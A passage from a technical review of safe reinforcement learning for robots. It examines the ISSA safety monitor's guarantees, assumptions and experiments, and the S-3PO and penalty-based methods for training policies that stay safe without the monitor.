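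The finite number of points to check can still be very large. Zhao and colleagues bound it using the width of the safe control set, but a search that doesn't know where this set is has to cover the whole range of actions. Suppose each command can vary from −10 to 10, and the safe cube has sides of length 1. A sufficiently fine grid has 21 values per command, which makes 441 points for two commands but about 7 quadrillion for twelve. For robots with many joints, the fallback is therefore guaranteed to find an answer in theory, but may not find it in time. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for such robots, also warns that sampling can require a lot of computation when there are many action dimensions.

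*FAITH* also points out that looking for the nearest safe action gives no guidance if none exists, since it doesn't define which action does the least harm. ISSA depends on the design rule to prevent that situation. Other monitors based on sampling handle it differently:

- *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests 100 or 200 candidate actions with a learned estimate of safety. If none passes, the monitor uses the average action of a policy trained for safety, without checking whether that action passes. This takes a fixed amount of time but guarantees less.
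- *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) stores a complete safe sequence of actions at each step and continues with it when sampling fails. This avoids the grid search, but the monitor must simulate whole trajectories and know a set of states where the system can remain safely.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let S be the set of states in which every obstacle is at least d_min away and φ is at or below zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that S is forward invariant under ISSA, whatever the learning policy proposes. The proof relies on the following assumptions:

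- The robot and the obstacles are circles on a flat floor, and the only constraint is the minimum distance between them.
- The robot's speed, acceleration and turning rate relative to an obstacle have known limits, and it can hold both the acceleration and the turning rate at zero.
- For every combination of acceleration and turning rate within these limits, some command produces it.
- At most one obstacle at a time has φ at or above zero.
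- The time step is so short that its effects on the calculation vanish.
- The dynamics are deterministic, and the simulator returns the true next state.

The formal assumptions don't include the simulator's accuracy, but the proof uses the same function f for the simulator and the world.

To show that a safe action always exists, let v be the robot's speed, a its acceleration, α the angle between its heading and the direction of the obstacle, and w the rate at which α changes. The distance then changes at a rate of ḋ = −v cos α, and this rate itself changes at

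d̈ = −a cos α + v w sin α.

The index doesn't rise as long as d̈ is at least n·dⁿ⁻¹·v cos α/k. If the robot is standing still, it can stay still. If it is moving sideways or away from the obstacle, the required d̈ is zero or negative, so it can hold its speed and angle. If it is approaching, it brakes fully and turns away where that helps. The worst case is a robot heading straight for the obstacle at top speed, because turning then has no immediate effect. Substituting this case into the inequality, with the largest distance at which φ can still be zero, gives the design rule.

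The grid argument then shows that ISSA finds a safe action, and each safe action keeps φ at or below zero. But this alone doesn't prevent a collision, because φ can be negative at a forbidden distance if the robot is moving away fast enough. The proof must also show that the robot can't cross d_min from outside. At d_min, φ ≤ 0 means σ − kḋ ≤ 0, so the distance is growing at a rate of at least σ/k. Since σ is positive, the robot must be moving away at that distance and can't cross inward.

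With several obstacles, the actions that suit one might be wrong for another. For example, if a second robot is following closely, braking for the obstacle ahead makes a collision from behind more likely. The proof avoids such conflicts by assuming that only one obstacle at a time is critical. All the others have negative indices, and a very short step can't make any of those indices positive.

Zhao and colleagues say that their assumptions are easy to meet in practice, and that most robots with independently driven wheels or tracks can produce the required combinations of acceleration and turning rate. A car with ordinary steering doesn't strictly meet the assumptions, because it can't turn while standing still.

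Moving obstacles make the assumptions more demanding, because every limit is relative to the obstacle. Suppose a person can walk towards the braking robot at 1.5 m/s and speed up at 1 m/s². The top relative speed is then 3.5 m/s, and only 3 m/s² of relative braking is guaranteed. Under the rule, k must be at least 1.17, so at a closing speed of 2 m/s the limit is about 2.8 m instead of 1.5 m. The simulator must also predict where the person will be at the next step, which is much harder than predicting the robot's own motion.

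### Time steps that are too long to ignore

Real controllers act at intervals, and the robot can cover some distance before the next correction. The first design rule ignores this distance. With η at zero, it also gives a robot that starts with a positive φ no guarantee of returning to S. A later version by Zhao and colleagues addresses both problems. It fixes n at 1 and replaces the rule with two conditions:

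σ > the largest distance the robot can lose in one step,

(η₀/Δt + v_max)/k ≤ min(−a_min, a_max).

Here Δt is the time step, a_max is the maximum acceleration, and η₀ is a positive number that sets how fast φ must fall. The required decrease at each step is η = η₀·|cos α|.

The 2024 preprint by Zhao and colleagues omits k from the second condition, so the left side is a speed and the right side an acceleration, and the units don't match. The proof in the same preprint divides by k, and the 2025 journal version includes k in the condition, so the journal version is the one to use. For the braking robot with steps of 0.1 s and η₀ = 0.02, the preprint's condition is 0.2 + 2 ≤ 4, which holds for every k. A designer could then choose k = 0.1, and at top speed φ would rise by 0.14 per step even under full braking. With the journal's condition, k must be at least 2.2/4 = 0.55.

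The robot can get up to 0.2 m closer to the forbidden zone in one step, so σ could be 0.21. At 2 m/s, φ now reaches zero at 1.81 m instead of 1.5 m. Most of the increase comes from σ, which the proof uses in two cases. Within about 0.2 m of the zone, φ can be at or below zero only if the robot is moving away. Farther out, the robot can't reach the zone in a single step.

The other assumptions also become stricter. The acceleration and turning rate must stay constant during each step, and the step must satisfy

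a_min/2 + v_max/(4Δt) > (a_m + v_max·w_m)(w_m − a_min/v_max)Δt,

where a_m and w_m are the largest magnitudes of acceleration and turning rate. If the braking robot could also turn at up to 1 rad/s, steps of up to about 0.12 s would be short enough. At 4 rad/s the limit would be about 0.07 s.

Obstacles must also be farther apart, because one that is harmless now could become critical within a step. Only one obstacle at a time may have an index above −Δφ, where Δφ is the largest change in φ that a single step can cause. For the braking robot, Δφ is at least 0.4. Even if the robot moves slowly between two pillars, their centres must therefore be at least 2.2 m apart, although the user's specification would allow a gap of 1.0 m. A robot in a crowded warehouse will often break this assumption. When it does, the guarantee no longer holds, although a safe action may still exist.

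### Returning from an unsafe state

A positive η brings the robot back to S if it starts outside. The braking robot always faces the obstacle, so cos α is 1 and φ falls by at least 0.02 per step. φ therefore takes at most 15 steps to fall from 0.3 to zero.

If a robot that can steer has the obstacle directly to its side, cos α is zero. Braking or accelerating then has no immediate effect on the distance, so the rule can't require φ to decrease. The robot could circle the obstacle at a constant distance forever while φ stays positive.

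Zhao and colleagues prevent this with a *convergence trigger*, a check that runs after ISSA has chosen an action. It intervenes when φ is positive and |cos α| is very small. If the robot is moving at half its top speed or more, the trigger replaces the action with a safe one that turns the robot noticeably. If the robot is slower, it first looks for a safe action with substantial acceleration or braking, so that the robot can gain the speed it needs for the turn to take effect.

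The threshold for |cos α| is the smaller of Δ_min/2 and √3/2, where Δ_min is the smallest change in cos α that a triggered turn can cause in one step. Since |cos α| starts below Δ_min/2 and the turn changes cos α by at least Δ_min, |cos α| is then above the threshold. The next ordinary step must then reduce φ by at least a fixed amount, so φ reaches zero after a finite number of steps as these reductions repeat. If the robot is still too close to the obstacle at that point, φ ≤ 0 means it is moving away, so it soon reaches S.

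The published limit on the recovery time contains another unit mismatch. It uses v_max divided by the available acceleration as a number of steps, but this ratio is a time in seconds. For the braking robot's limits, the ratio is 0.5. From a standstill, a robot with these limits needs 0.5 s, or five steps of 0.1 s, to reach half its top speed at the acceleration that the trigger requires. The recovery time is still finite, but it can be longer than the published limit.

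The trigger also needs more information than the original rule, including Δ_min and the turning rates the robot can reach at high speed. Zhao and colleagues obtain these values by querying the simulator. They apply extreme commands to measure the limits on acceleration. To estimate Δ_min, they simulate many approaches to an obstacle and take the smallest change in cos α. This avoids the need for equations of the dynamics, but the smallest value in a sample can be larger than the true minimum. The theorem assumes the true minimum, so a designer who relies on sampled values should leave a margin.

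## What did the querying monitor achieve, cost and assume?

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, ISSA prevented every constraint violation during training and reduced the agent's reward only slightly. However, the monitor could look ahead in a perfect simulator, and none of the algorithms it was compared with could.

### Eight tasks without a violation

The main tests used eight Safety Gym tasks and a point robot with two commands, one for driving and one for turning. The robot has to reach a goal in six tasks and push a box to a goal in the other two. Each task has one or four obstacles, either pillars or hazards.

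Zhao and colleagues trained the learning policy with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that does not account for cost. They compared the combination of PPO and ISSA against PPO alone, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, CPO, and PPO with the learned linear safety layer. They set the cost limit to zero for CPO and the Lagrangian method, and trained every method five times on each task.

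PPO with ISSA had zero cost on all eight tasks, even when cost was averaged over the whole of training, including the early steps before the policy had learned anything. The table gives the other methods' cost per episode at the end of training and the reward with ISSA, all as multiples of PPO's. Small hazards have a radius of 0.05 m, while large hazards and pillars have a size of 0.15 m.

| Task | Cost, Lagrangian | Cost, CPO | Cost, safety layer | Reward, ISSA |
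|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 small hazard | 1.59 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Goal, 4 small hazards | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Goal, 1 large hazard | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Goal, 4 large hazards | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Goal, 1 pillar | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Goal, 4 pillars | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Push, 1 large hazard | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Push, 4 large hazards | 0.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.73 |

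With a single small hazard, the constrained learners were about as unsafe as PPO. Zhao and colleagues note that the learners' advantage shrinks as obstacles become fewer and smaller. This fits the explanation that such algorithms need frequent cost signals.

Some of the baseline figures may be copying errors. CPO's episode cost is exactly 0.328 times PPO's on three different tasks, and both of the safety layer's cost figures are the same to three decimals on two tasks. The zeros for ISSA don't depend on these numbers.

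None of the 40 training runs, five on each of eight tasks, had a violation. By the 3/n rule of thumb, up to about 7.5% of similar runs could still have one. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more runs or a proof that covers the robot in question.

### What the 95% compares

The abstract reports that ISSA gains 95% ± 9% of the reward of "state-of-the-art safe DRL [deep reinforcement learning] methods". These are the Lagrangian method, CPO and the safety layer, not unconstrained PPO. Dividing ISSA's reward by that of each method on each task gives 24 ratios with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 9%, so the ±9% describes variation between comparisons. The ratios range from 75% to 109%, with both extremes against the Lagrangian method.

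ISSA earned 94% of PPO's reward on average. The two averages are close because the safe methods earned nearly as much as PPO: 98% for the Lagrangian method, 96% for CPO and 103% for the safety layer. The safety layer kept its reward partly because it hardly restricted the robot, as its episode cost was still 95% of PPO's on average.

ISSA lost the most reward on the task of pushing a box past four hazards, where it earned 73% of PPO's reward. But CPO and the Lagrangian method earned similar shares, 76% and 72%, and both still entered hazards. On this task, avoiding hazards seems to reduce reward considerably whichever method the agent uses.

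### Time steps and recovery

Another experiment tested the effect of querying the simulator with the wrong time step. The robot held each command for 0.01 seconds, and its nominal policy drove forward at constant speed. When the monitor checked the state 0.01 seconds ahead, the index fell steadily to below zero. When it checked only 0.00001 seconds ahead, as if time were continuous, the index jumped to a large positive value between the 50th and 60th steps.

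The second version approved actions that were safe for an instant but not for the whole step, so a designer has to match the query's time interval to the real controller's.

Zhao and colleagues also started the robot in states where it was already violating the constraint. In 20 trials, ISSA with the convergence trigger brought the robot back to the safe set within 100 steps, while PPO's cost fluctuated with no tendency to recover. Their original 2021 paper reported the same outcome for ISSA without the trigger, so the test supports the claim that ISSA can recover but gives no evidence that the trigger helps.

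### Choosing the index and the number of directions

Safety Gym's default cost depends only on the robot's distance from an obstacle, and an index based on distance alone can leave the robot with no safe action. The safety layer corrects actions using this cost, so even with accurate predictions it can reach states where no correction is good enough. This may explain part of the layer's poor performance. Zhao and colleagues give it as a second reason, alongside the error in the layer's linear approximation.

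Zhao and colleagues measured how much a larger k reduced reward on the goal task with four large hazards. In all the main experiments they used n = 1, with k = 0.375 for small hazards and k = 0.5 for the larger obstacles.

With n = 1, however, the design rule depends only on top speed and braking strength, so the size of the obstacle shouldn't matter. The point robot can accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². If it brakes equally hard, k = 0.375 is large enough for speeds up to 0.94 m/s, and k = 0.5 for speeds up to 1.25 m/s. The published settings omit the top speed and σ, so they aren't enough to check whether both k values satisfy the rule. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA)*, He's code page for the 2021 paper, lists n, k and σ as user-set options and gives σ = 0.04 in its example. At a top speed of 1.25 m/s, that margin would cover the distance lost in one step only if the step were shorter than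 0.032 seconds.

Reward increased with the number of search directions, up to about ten. On the same task, the monitor's reward with three directions was 74% of its reward with ten, and with five it was 83%. This is consistent with the larger corrections that a search with few directions produces.

### Twelve joints and half a second

Zhao and colleagues also tested ISSA on Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 commands and 80 state variables. It had to reach a goal while avoiding one large hazard. Over five training runs, the robot with ISSA had no violations and earned more reward than with any other method, including unconstrained PPO. CPO and the Lagrangian method did much worse than PPO, which suggests they had trouble learning to walk while reducing violations. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the monitored robot beat PPO, and five runs on one task aren't enough to show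 that monitoring generally helps a walking robot learn.

They then timed 200 searches for each robot and number of directions, without parallel computing.

| Robot | Directions | Average time | First search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 3 | 0.023 s | 96.2% |
| Point | 10 | 0.076 s | 100% |
| Four-legged | 3 | 0.068 s | 80.2% |
| Four-legged | 10 | 0.228 s | 92.5% |
| Four-legged | 20 | 0.461 s | 98.1% |
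| Four-legged | 100 | 2.190 s | 100% |

The experiments used 10 directions for the point robot and 20 for the four-legged one. The four-legged robot has six times as many commands but needed only twice as many directions for a high success rate. Searching the same number of directions took three times as long for the four-legged robot because its physics takes longer to simulate. On the point robot, simulation took up 98% of the search time.

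During training, the simulation pauses while the monitor searches, but a real robot would keep moving. At 1 m/s, a robot travels 46 cm, about three times the radius of a large hazard, in 0.461 seconds. The monitor searches only when the nominal action is unsafe, which is when a delay is most dangerous.

With 20 directions, the first search failed in about four of the 200 calls for the four-legged robot, and the monitor then fell back on its grid search. Zhao and colleagues warn that the grid search can be too slow for real-time control. With only three directions, the first search failed a fifth of the time, yet each direction still took about 0.023 seconds. This suggests that the grid search was quick here or that the timings exclude it.

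The directions are independent, so a computer can search them in parallel. With 20 processors and no overhead, the four-legged robot's search would take about 0.023 seconds. To test harder cases, Zhao and colleagues made a problem in which only half the range of each command is safe. With 12 commands, the safe part is 1/4,096 of the whole. They increased the number of directions exponentially with the number of commands, and the time for a parallel search stayed nearly constant. But this requires enough processors to search all those directions at once, which may be impractical on a small robot.

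Zhao and colleagues plan to try replacing the physics simulator with a faster model. The monitor would then also depend on that model's errors.

### How model-free is the monitor?

ISSA, the monitor attached to PPO, predicts the next state for every action it checks, so it isn't model-free by the usual definition, which rules out using a model of the dynamics. PPO itself is model-free. Zhao and colleagues call ISSA model-free because it needs no equations of motion.

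In a later paper, ISSA's originators similarly describe reliance on either white-box or black-box dynamics models as a limitation of earlier safe control methods (Zhao, He and Liu, 2023).

The monitor used several kinds of prior knowledge in the experiments:

| What the monitor used | Where it came from | What a real robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| The next state for any action | The training simulator | An accurate simulator or learned model |
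| Repeated tests from one state | Saving and restoring the simulator | A full estimate of the robot's current state |
| Distances to obstacles and how fast they change | Positions in the simulator | A map, or sensors that find every obstacle |
| Limits on speed and acceleration | Offline measurements in simulation | Specifications, or tests at full power |
| Control of acceleration and turning | A low-level controller | A controller that works on every surface |

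The monitor's most important assumption is access to a simulator. In the experiments, it queried the same program that ran the training environment, so its predictions contained no model error. The results therefore show how well ISSA works with perfect predictions.

The monitor also had better information than the policy it was correcting. The policy received readings from motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances, while the monitor could copy the full physical state, including the exact positions of the obstacles. A real robot would have to estimate that state from its sensors before it could make a query.

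Measuring acceleration limits by issuing extreme commands is easy in a simulator. On a real machine, someone would have to drive fast and brake hard before the monitor could prevent accidents. An empty test track would make this fairly safe for a wheeled robot, but safe conditions are much harder to arrange for a drone.

ISSA still needs less than the white-box monitors do. It requires no gradients, no dynamics that are linear in the action, no safe starting policy and no data on past accidents. For a legged robot, whose feet repeatedly hit the ground, a simulator may be much easier to obtain than equations that engineers can analyse.

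### Which experiments does the proof cover?

ISSA's guarantee requires every combination of acceleration and turning rate within the stated limits to be achievable by some command within one time step. Zhao and colleagues report that the point robot's low-level controller reaches any acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² and any turning rate up to 4 rad/s within 6 milliseconds. They state that the four-legged robot's velocity controllers also meet the requirement, but don't give its limits or response times.

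The four-legged robot may not meet the theorem's braking assumption. A wheeled robot can brake at almost any moment, but a walking robot slows down by pushing against the ground. If most of its feet are in the air, it may have to finish the stride first, and if it has fallen over, it may not be able to produce the required motion at all. A designer could assume weaker braking, but that limit would have to hold in every posture, and the design rule would then require a larger k. Until someone measures such a limit, the four-legged robot's runs without violations are experimental evidence, and the theorem may not apply to them.

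The main point-robot experiments don't match the theorems exactly either. The first theorem assumes vanishingly short time steps, while Safety Gym uses finite ones. The second theorem allows finite steps but requires a positive η, and the main experiments set η to zero. Setting η to zero probably matters little for a robot that starts in the safe set, because η serves mainly to bring back a robot that starts outside it.

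Both theorems assume that only one obstacle is critical at a time, which is a bigger concern because half of the eight tasks have four obstacles. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often two were critical at once. The robot still avoided violations, so the method may work in more cases than the proof covers. Zhao and colleagues say that dense clutter, where several constraints are active together, still needs new theory and algorithms.

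### Was the comparison fair?

CPO and the Lagrangian method had to learn from violations they had already committed, while ISSA could test an action, undo it and try another. The two-worlds argument shows that no algorithm without comparable information could have matched ISSA's zero violations from the first step. The other two methods' failure to match it is therefore weak evidence about how well they learn.

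The extra tests also use computation that isn't included in the number of training steps. Every method trained in batches of 30,000 steps, but ISSA simulated additional steps whenever it corrected an action. In the braking example, the search needed about six queries per direction, and at that rate ten directions would add about 60 simulated steps to each correction.

The comparison is more informative about the finished agents. CPO and the Lagrangian method were allowed to violate constraints throughout training, and their final policies still did. Where an accurate simulator is available during operation, adding a monitor like ISSA would be safer than relying on either policy alone.

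The experiments don't show how much of ISSA's success comes from its safety index and boundary search, and how much any competent monitor could achieve with perfect predictions. ISSA could query a simulator, but the only other monitor tested, the safety layer, had to learn the effects of actions from data. A fairer test of ISSA's design would give other monitors the same simulator. Model predictive shielding, for example, could use it without a safety index.

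### The case for assuming a simulator

Zhao and colleagues argue that black-box models, whether digital twins or neural networks, are often available. Manufacturers already use detailed simulators for some machines. A monitor that can query one of these saves engineers from deriving equations and finding a barrier function by hand. The monitor could also stay in place after training, for situations that the robot's policy handles badly.

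This argument is stronger for digital twins than for neural networks. A network needs data from the machine, which someone has to collect before the monitor can use the network to keep the machine safe. A digital twin avoids this problem only if its designers already know the machine well. The 2025 journal version acknowledges that it does not formally analyze the black-box model's accuracy.

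## Does the policy stay safe when the monitor is removed?

ISSA prevented violations while the policy was learning, but the finished policy has never acted without it. The braking robot's policy might learn to drive towards its goal without slowing for obstacles, because ISSA brakes whenever it has to. The robot would then be safe and earn a good reward with the monitor on, but would hit the first obstacle in its path if the monitor were removed.

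Sun and colleagues designed S-3PO (Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization) for this problem. It keeps ISSA on during training and penalizes the agent for the harm each rejected action would have done. Other researchers have tried simpler training signals or none.

### What a corrected learner can't see

A monitor that picks the nearest safe action often replaces many proposals with the same action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. At 1.6 m from the obstacle and 2 m/s, the gentlest braking that ISSA allows the braking robot is about 1.82 m/s². Whether the policy proposes to coast or to brake at 1 m/s², the robot brakes at 1.82 m/s², reaches the same next state and earns the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from its data which proposal is better.

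Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that predicts the future reward of each action, and then shift the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. When the monitor corrects different proposed actions to the same safe action, an accurate critic predicts the same reward for all of them, so it gives the policy no direction to shift in. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this in one state of a simulated quadrotor drone by updating an action 50 times with a trained critic. The action converged to the best safe action without a monitor, but with one, the proposed action never became safe and even the corrected action was not the best one. They add that errors in the critic can weaken this effect in practice.

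Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach goals among obstacles while a barrier-function monitor corrected its velocity, then tested it with and without the monitor in 1,000 random layouts. It reached the goal in 98.8% of them with the monitor and 38.7% without it. A policy trained without a monitor reached it in 51.4%. The task reward penalized collisions, but a robot with a working monitor doesn't collide, so its policy never receives the penalty.

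### The case for leaving the monitor on

One option is to keep the monitor in place permanently. A perfect monitor, one that blocks only the actions that leave the maximal safe set, need not reduce reward, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that this remains true when the policy trains with the monitor in place and receives no safety signal. The policy may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, but the monitor prevents the robot from carrying them out.

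ISSA isn't a perfect monitor in this sense. It stops the braking robot from coasting at 1.6 m, although the robot could coast for three more steps and still stop at the 0.5 m line. The theorem's safety argument would apply to any monitor that keeps the robot in a forward-invariant set, but its reward claim would not.

Two papers from late 2026 also keep the monitor. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to minimise what an opponent can exploit. The same monitor runs in training and deployment, so the policy is exposed to the consequences of its corrections and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. Neither paper puts a safety term in the task reward. *FAITH* argues that optimising one policy for both reward and safety can pull its updates in different directions. However, its monitor learns from stored experience that includes unsafe transitions, so the method doesn't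 offer zero-violation exploration.

Sometimes a monitor can't be kept once the robot is in use. Sun and colleagues expect that querying a digital twin will take too much computation at that stage, and ISSA's search took almost half a second per correction on a four-legged robot. Yang, Werner and colleagues point to noisy position estimates, which make a monitor hard to run on a real humanoid. A policy that rarely needs correcting is useful even if the monitor stays, because each search for a correction takes time.

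### Penalties for interventions

The simplest signal is a fixed penalty each time the monitor intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues compared training with and without one on a simulated pendulum and on a drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten runs of each. On average, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The table shows how often the monitor still intervened on the drone after training, for a monitor that picks the nearest safe action and for one that switches to a fallback controller.

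| Learning algorithm | Nearest action, no penalty | Nearest action, penalty | Fallback, no penalty | Fallback, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | 46% | 2% | 41% | 1% |
| DQN, discrete actions | 12% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| PPO, continuous actions | 47% | 44% | 27% | 8% |
| SAC, continuous actions | 52% | 49% | 17% | 4% |
| TD3, continuous actions | 26% | 26% | 5% | 5% |

The penalty worked well for agents that choose from a short list of actions. It had almost no effect on agents with continuous actions and a nearest-action monitor, the combination ISSA uses. This may be partly because a fixed penalty is the same for a slightly unsafe action as for a very unsafe one, so it doesn't show which way to change a continuous action. Krasowski and colleagues also observed that nearest-action corrections leave the system at the edge of its safe set, where few actions are safe, so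 one correction soon leads to another.

Another remedy has the agent learn as if it had chosen the corrected action itself. For PPO with continuous actions and a nearest-action monitor, the intervention rate rose to 68%. PPO assumes that its training data come from its own policy, and the corrected actions break that assumption.

The monitor stayed on in all these tests and prevented every violation, so the intervention rates are only indirect evidence of how the policies would behave without it. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty might need careful tuning in other environments, or fail altogether if the agent finds a way to exploit the reward.

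A penalty can also grow with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues subtract

w · ‖a − a\*‖²

from the reward, where a is the proposed action, a\* the corrected one and w a weight. In the braking example, coasting costs 3.3w and braking at 1 m/s² costs 0.67w, so the agent can now tell which proposal is better. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns which actions lead to corrections later on.

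Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies, including flights with real drones, in which such penalties often gave better results than fixed penalties or none. In their own tests with the A2C algorithm, the penalty raised reward clearly on a pendulum and a drone, and slightly on a building's energy management. It slightly lowered reward on a navigation task where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. A large weight w substantially reduced performance on the pendulum.

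### The imaginary cost

Sun and colleagues have two objections to these penalties. The size of a correction may say little about how dangerous the proposal was, and a penalty can always lose out to a large enough reward. S-3PO therefore measures danger with the safety index φ and treats it as a constraint instead of subtracting it from the reward. The *imaginary cost* of proposing a in state s is

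Δφ = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a\*)),

where f returns the next state. The robot carries out only a\*, so φ(f(s, a)) describes a state that it never enters. ISSA has to query both next states anyway to do its job, so the imaginary cost needs hardly any extra computation.

The braking robot at 1.6 m and 2 m/s, its top speed, shows how this differs from the size of the correction. The index is φ = 0.5 − d + 0.5v, again ignoring σ.

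| Proposed action | Index if the robot did it | Size of correction | Imaginary cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 0.10 | 5.82 | 0.10 |
| Coast | 0.10 | 1.82 | 0.10 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 0.045 | 0.82 | 0.045 |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | −0.065 | 0 | 0 |

For the first three proposals, ISSA brakes at 1.82 m/s², which brings the index to zero. The robot is already at top speed, so accelerating would have the same effect as coasting. The imaginary cost is the same for both, but the squared correction is ten times as large for accelerating. When a command's effect is proportional to its size, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, so the imaginary cost has an advantage only when some commands have more effect for their size than others.

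The imaginary cost also reflects the monitor's safety margins. Coasting at 1.6 m has an imaginary cost of 0.10 even though the robot could still stop in time, so the agent learns to keep those margins as well as avoid collisions.

### Turning it into a constraint

S-3PO uses SCPO's running maximum to require that the expected largest imaginary cost of an episode be no more than zero. Training then repeats three steps:

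1. The robot drives for a batch of episodes with ISSA on, and the program records each proposal, the reward and the imaginary cost.
2. Two critics learn to predict future reward and how much further the episode's largest imaginary cost will rise.
3. The algorithm changes the policy to increase predicted reward, within a trust region and subject to the constraint.

The constraint on each update is

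J_D + A_D + 2(H + 1) · ε · √(δ/2) ≤ 0.

J_D is the current policy's average largest imaginary cost, and A_D is the predicted change. The last term is a safety margin. H is the length of an episode, δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest predicted effect, in any state, of letting the new policy choose one action. With the published settings of H = 1,000 and δ = 0.02, the margin is about 200ε. Even an ε of 0.001 gives a margin of 0.2, twice the imaginary cost of coasting at 1.6 m.

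The left side of the constraint is an upper limit on the new policy's expected largest imaginary cost, which can't be negative. An update can therefore satisfy the constraint exactly only if the new policy needs no corrections, and a small step from a policy that still needs many will rarely achieve that. When the constraint has no solution, S-3PO takes a recovery step that only reduces imaginary cost. Early in training it accepts updates that lower the reward, but later it rejects them, so the policy learns to be safe before it learns to do its task well.

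The cost critic learns to predict how much further the highest imaginary cost so far will rise by the end of the episode. If the imaginary costs in an episode are 0, 0.1, 0.045, 0.2 and 0, the critic's targets are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The targets can only stay level or fall, so Sun and colleagues add weight to the critic's error whenever it predicts a value above the previous step's target.

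The paper's main theorem bounds how much reward a single update can lose. It doesn't show that the final policy is the best safe one, although the paper calls its policies optimal.

### When zero imaginary cost means zero violations

Sun and colleagues prove a lemma that connects training to driving without the monitor. For a given policy and a starting state with φ at or below zero, these two conditions are equivalent:

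- With the monitor on, the imaginary cost is zero at every step.
- With the monitor off, φ never rises above zero.

The imaginary cost is positive exactly when the monitor changes an action. If the cost stays at zero throughout, the robot would have taken the same path without the monitor. Conversely, if the robot keeps φ at or below zero on its own, the monitor does not change its actions. The lemma relies on deterministic dynamics and a simulator that matches the robot.

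It also requires the condition to hold on every trajectory the policy can produce, because a small imaginary cost doesn't guarantee a small real one. Suppose the policy needs one correction, worth 0.1, in every tenth episode. The expected largest imaginary cost is only 0.01. With the monitor on, the robot brakes and continues from a state with φ = 0. With the monitor off, it coasts to 1.4 m, where φ is 0.1. ISSA never let the robot enter such a state during training, so the policy has no experience of it and may well coast again.

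Training enforces the condition only in expectation, and Sun and colleagues leave the link between this and the condition itself to future work. An expected value of exactly zero would be enough, but the algorithm can only estimate that value from a limited number of episodes, as with an ordinary cost limit of zero.

### Nine tasks with the monitor off

Sun and colleagues published S-3PO in June 2025 at a conference on learning and control. They tested it in simulation on nine tasks from the GUARD benchmark, in which a robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards or pillars. The robots were a point robot, a three-link swimmer, a four-legged "ant" with eight control inputs and a two-legged walker with ten. Training took 200 epochs of 30,000 steps, or 250 epochs for the walker. After each epoch, the policy ran for 10,000 steps without the monitor.

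The table gives the cost per episode in the last of these tests, averaged over two training runs. TRPO is a standard trust-region algorithm that ignores cost. "TRPO with ISSA" was trained with the monitor but without a safety signal.

| Task | TRPO | SCPO | TRPO with ISSA | S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.262 | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.521 | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.171 |
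| Point, 1 pillar | 0.241 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.411 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.155 | 0.259 | 0.691 | 0.015 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.384 | 0.392 | 0.260 | 0.031 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.356 | 0.238 | 0.383 | 0 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.240 | 0.142 | 0.354 | 0.344 |

S-3PO had no cost on four tasks and very little on three others. Its cost was lower than SCPO's on six of the nine tasks, but on the walker it was higher than that of TRPO, which doesn't use cost in training. Each figure comes from about 20 full-length episodes, so by the 3/n rule of thumb, a measured cost of zero is compatible with violations in up to 15% of episodes. S-3PO earned 92% of TRPO's reward on average, and its lowest share was 78%, on the task with eight pillars.

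When the monitor was removed after training, TRPO with ISSA was safer than plain TRPO on seven tasks. This is the opposite of what Yang, Werner and colleagues found, and it shows that training with a monitor doesn't always make a policy less safe without one. The monitor's corrections can still affect the reward, for instance by slowing the robot down, and that may be enough to teach some policies to stay away from hazards.

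The figures from the final training epoch, with the monitor on, are less tidy than the claim of zero training violations.

| Task | Cost, TRPO with ISSA | Cost, S-3PO | Interventions per 1,000 steps, TRPO with ISSA | Interventions per 1,000 steps, S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0 | 0 | 271 | 29 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.014 | 0 | 178 | 12 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.015 | 0 | 343 | 34 |
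| Point, 1 pillar | 0.002 | 0 | 317 | 6 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.043 | 0 | 204 | 12 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 0.071 | 0 | 352 | 23 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0 | 0.0001 | 124 | 38 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.352 | 0 | 28 | 0.1 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.206 | 0.267 | 32 | 32 |

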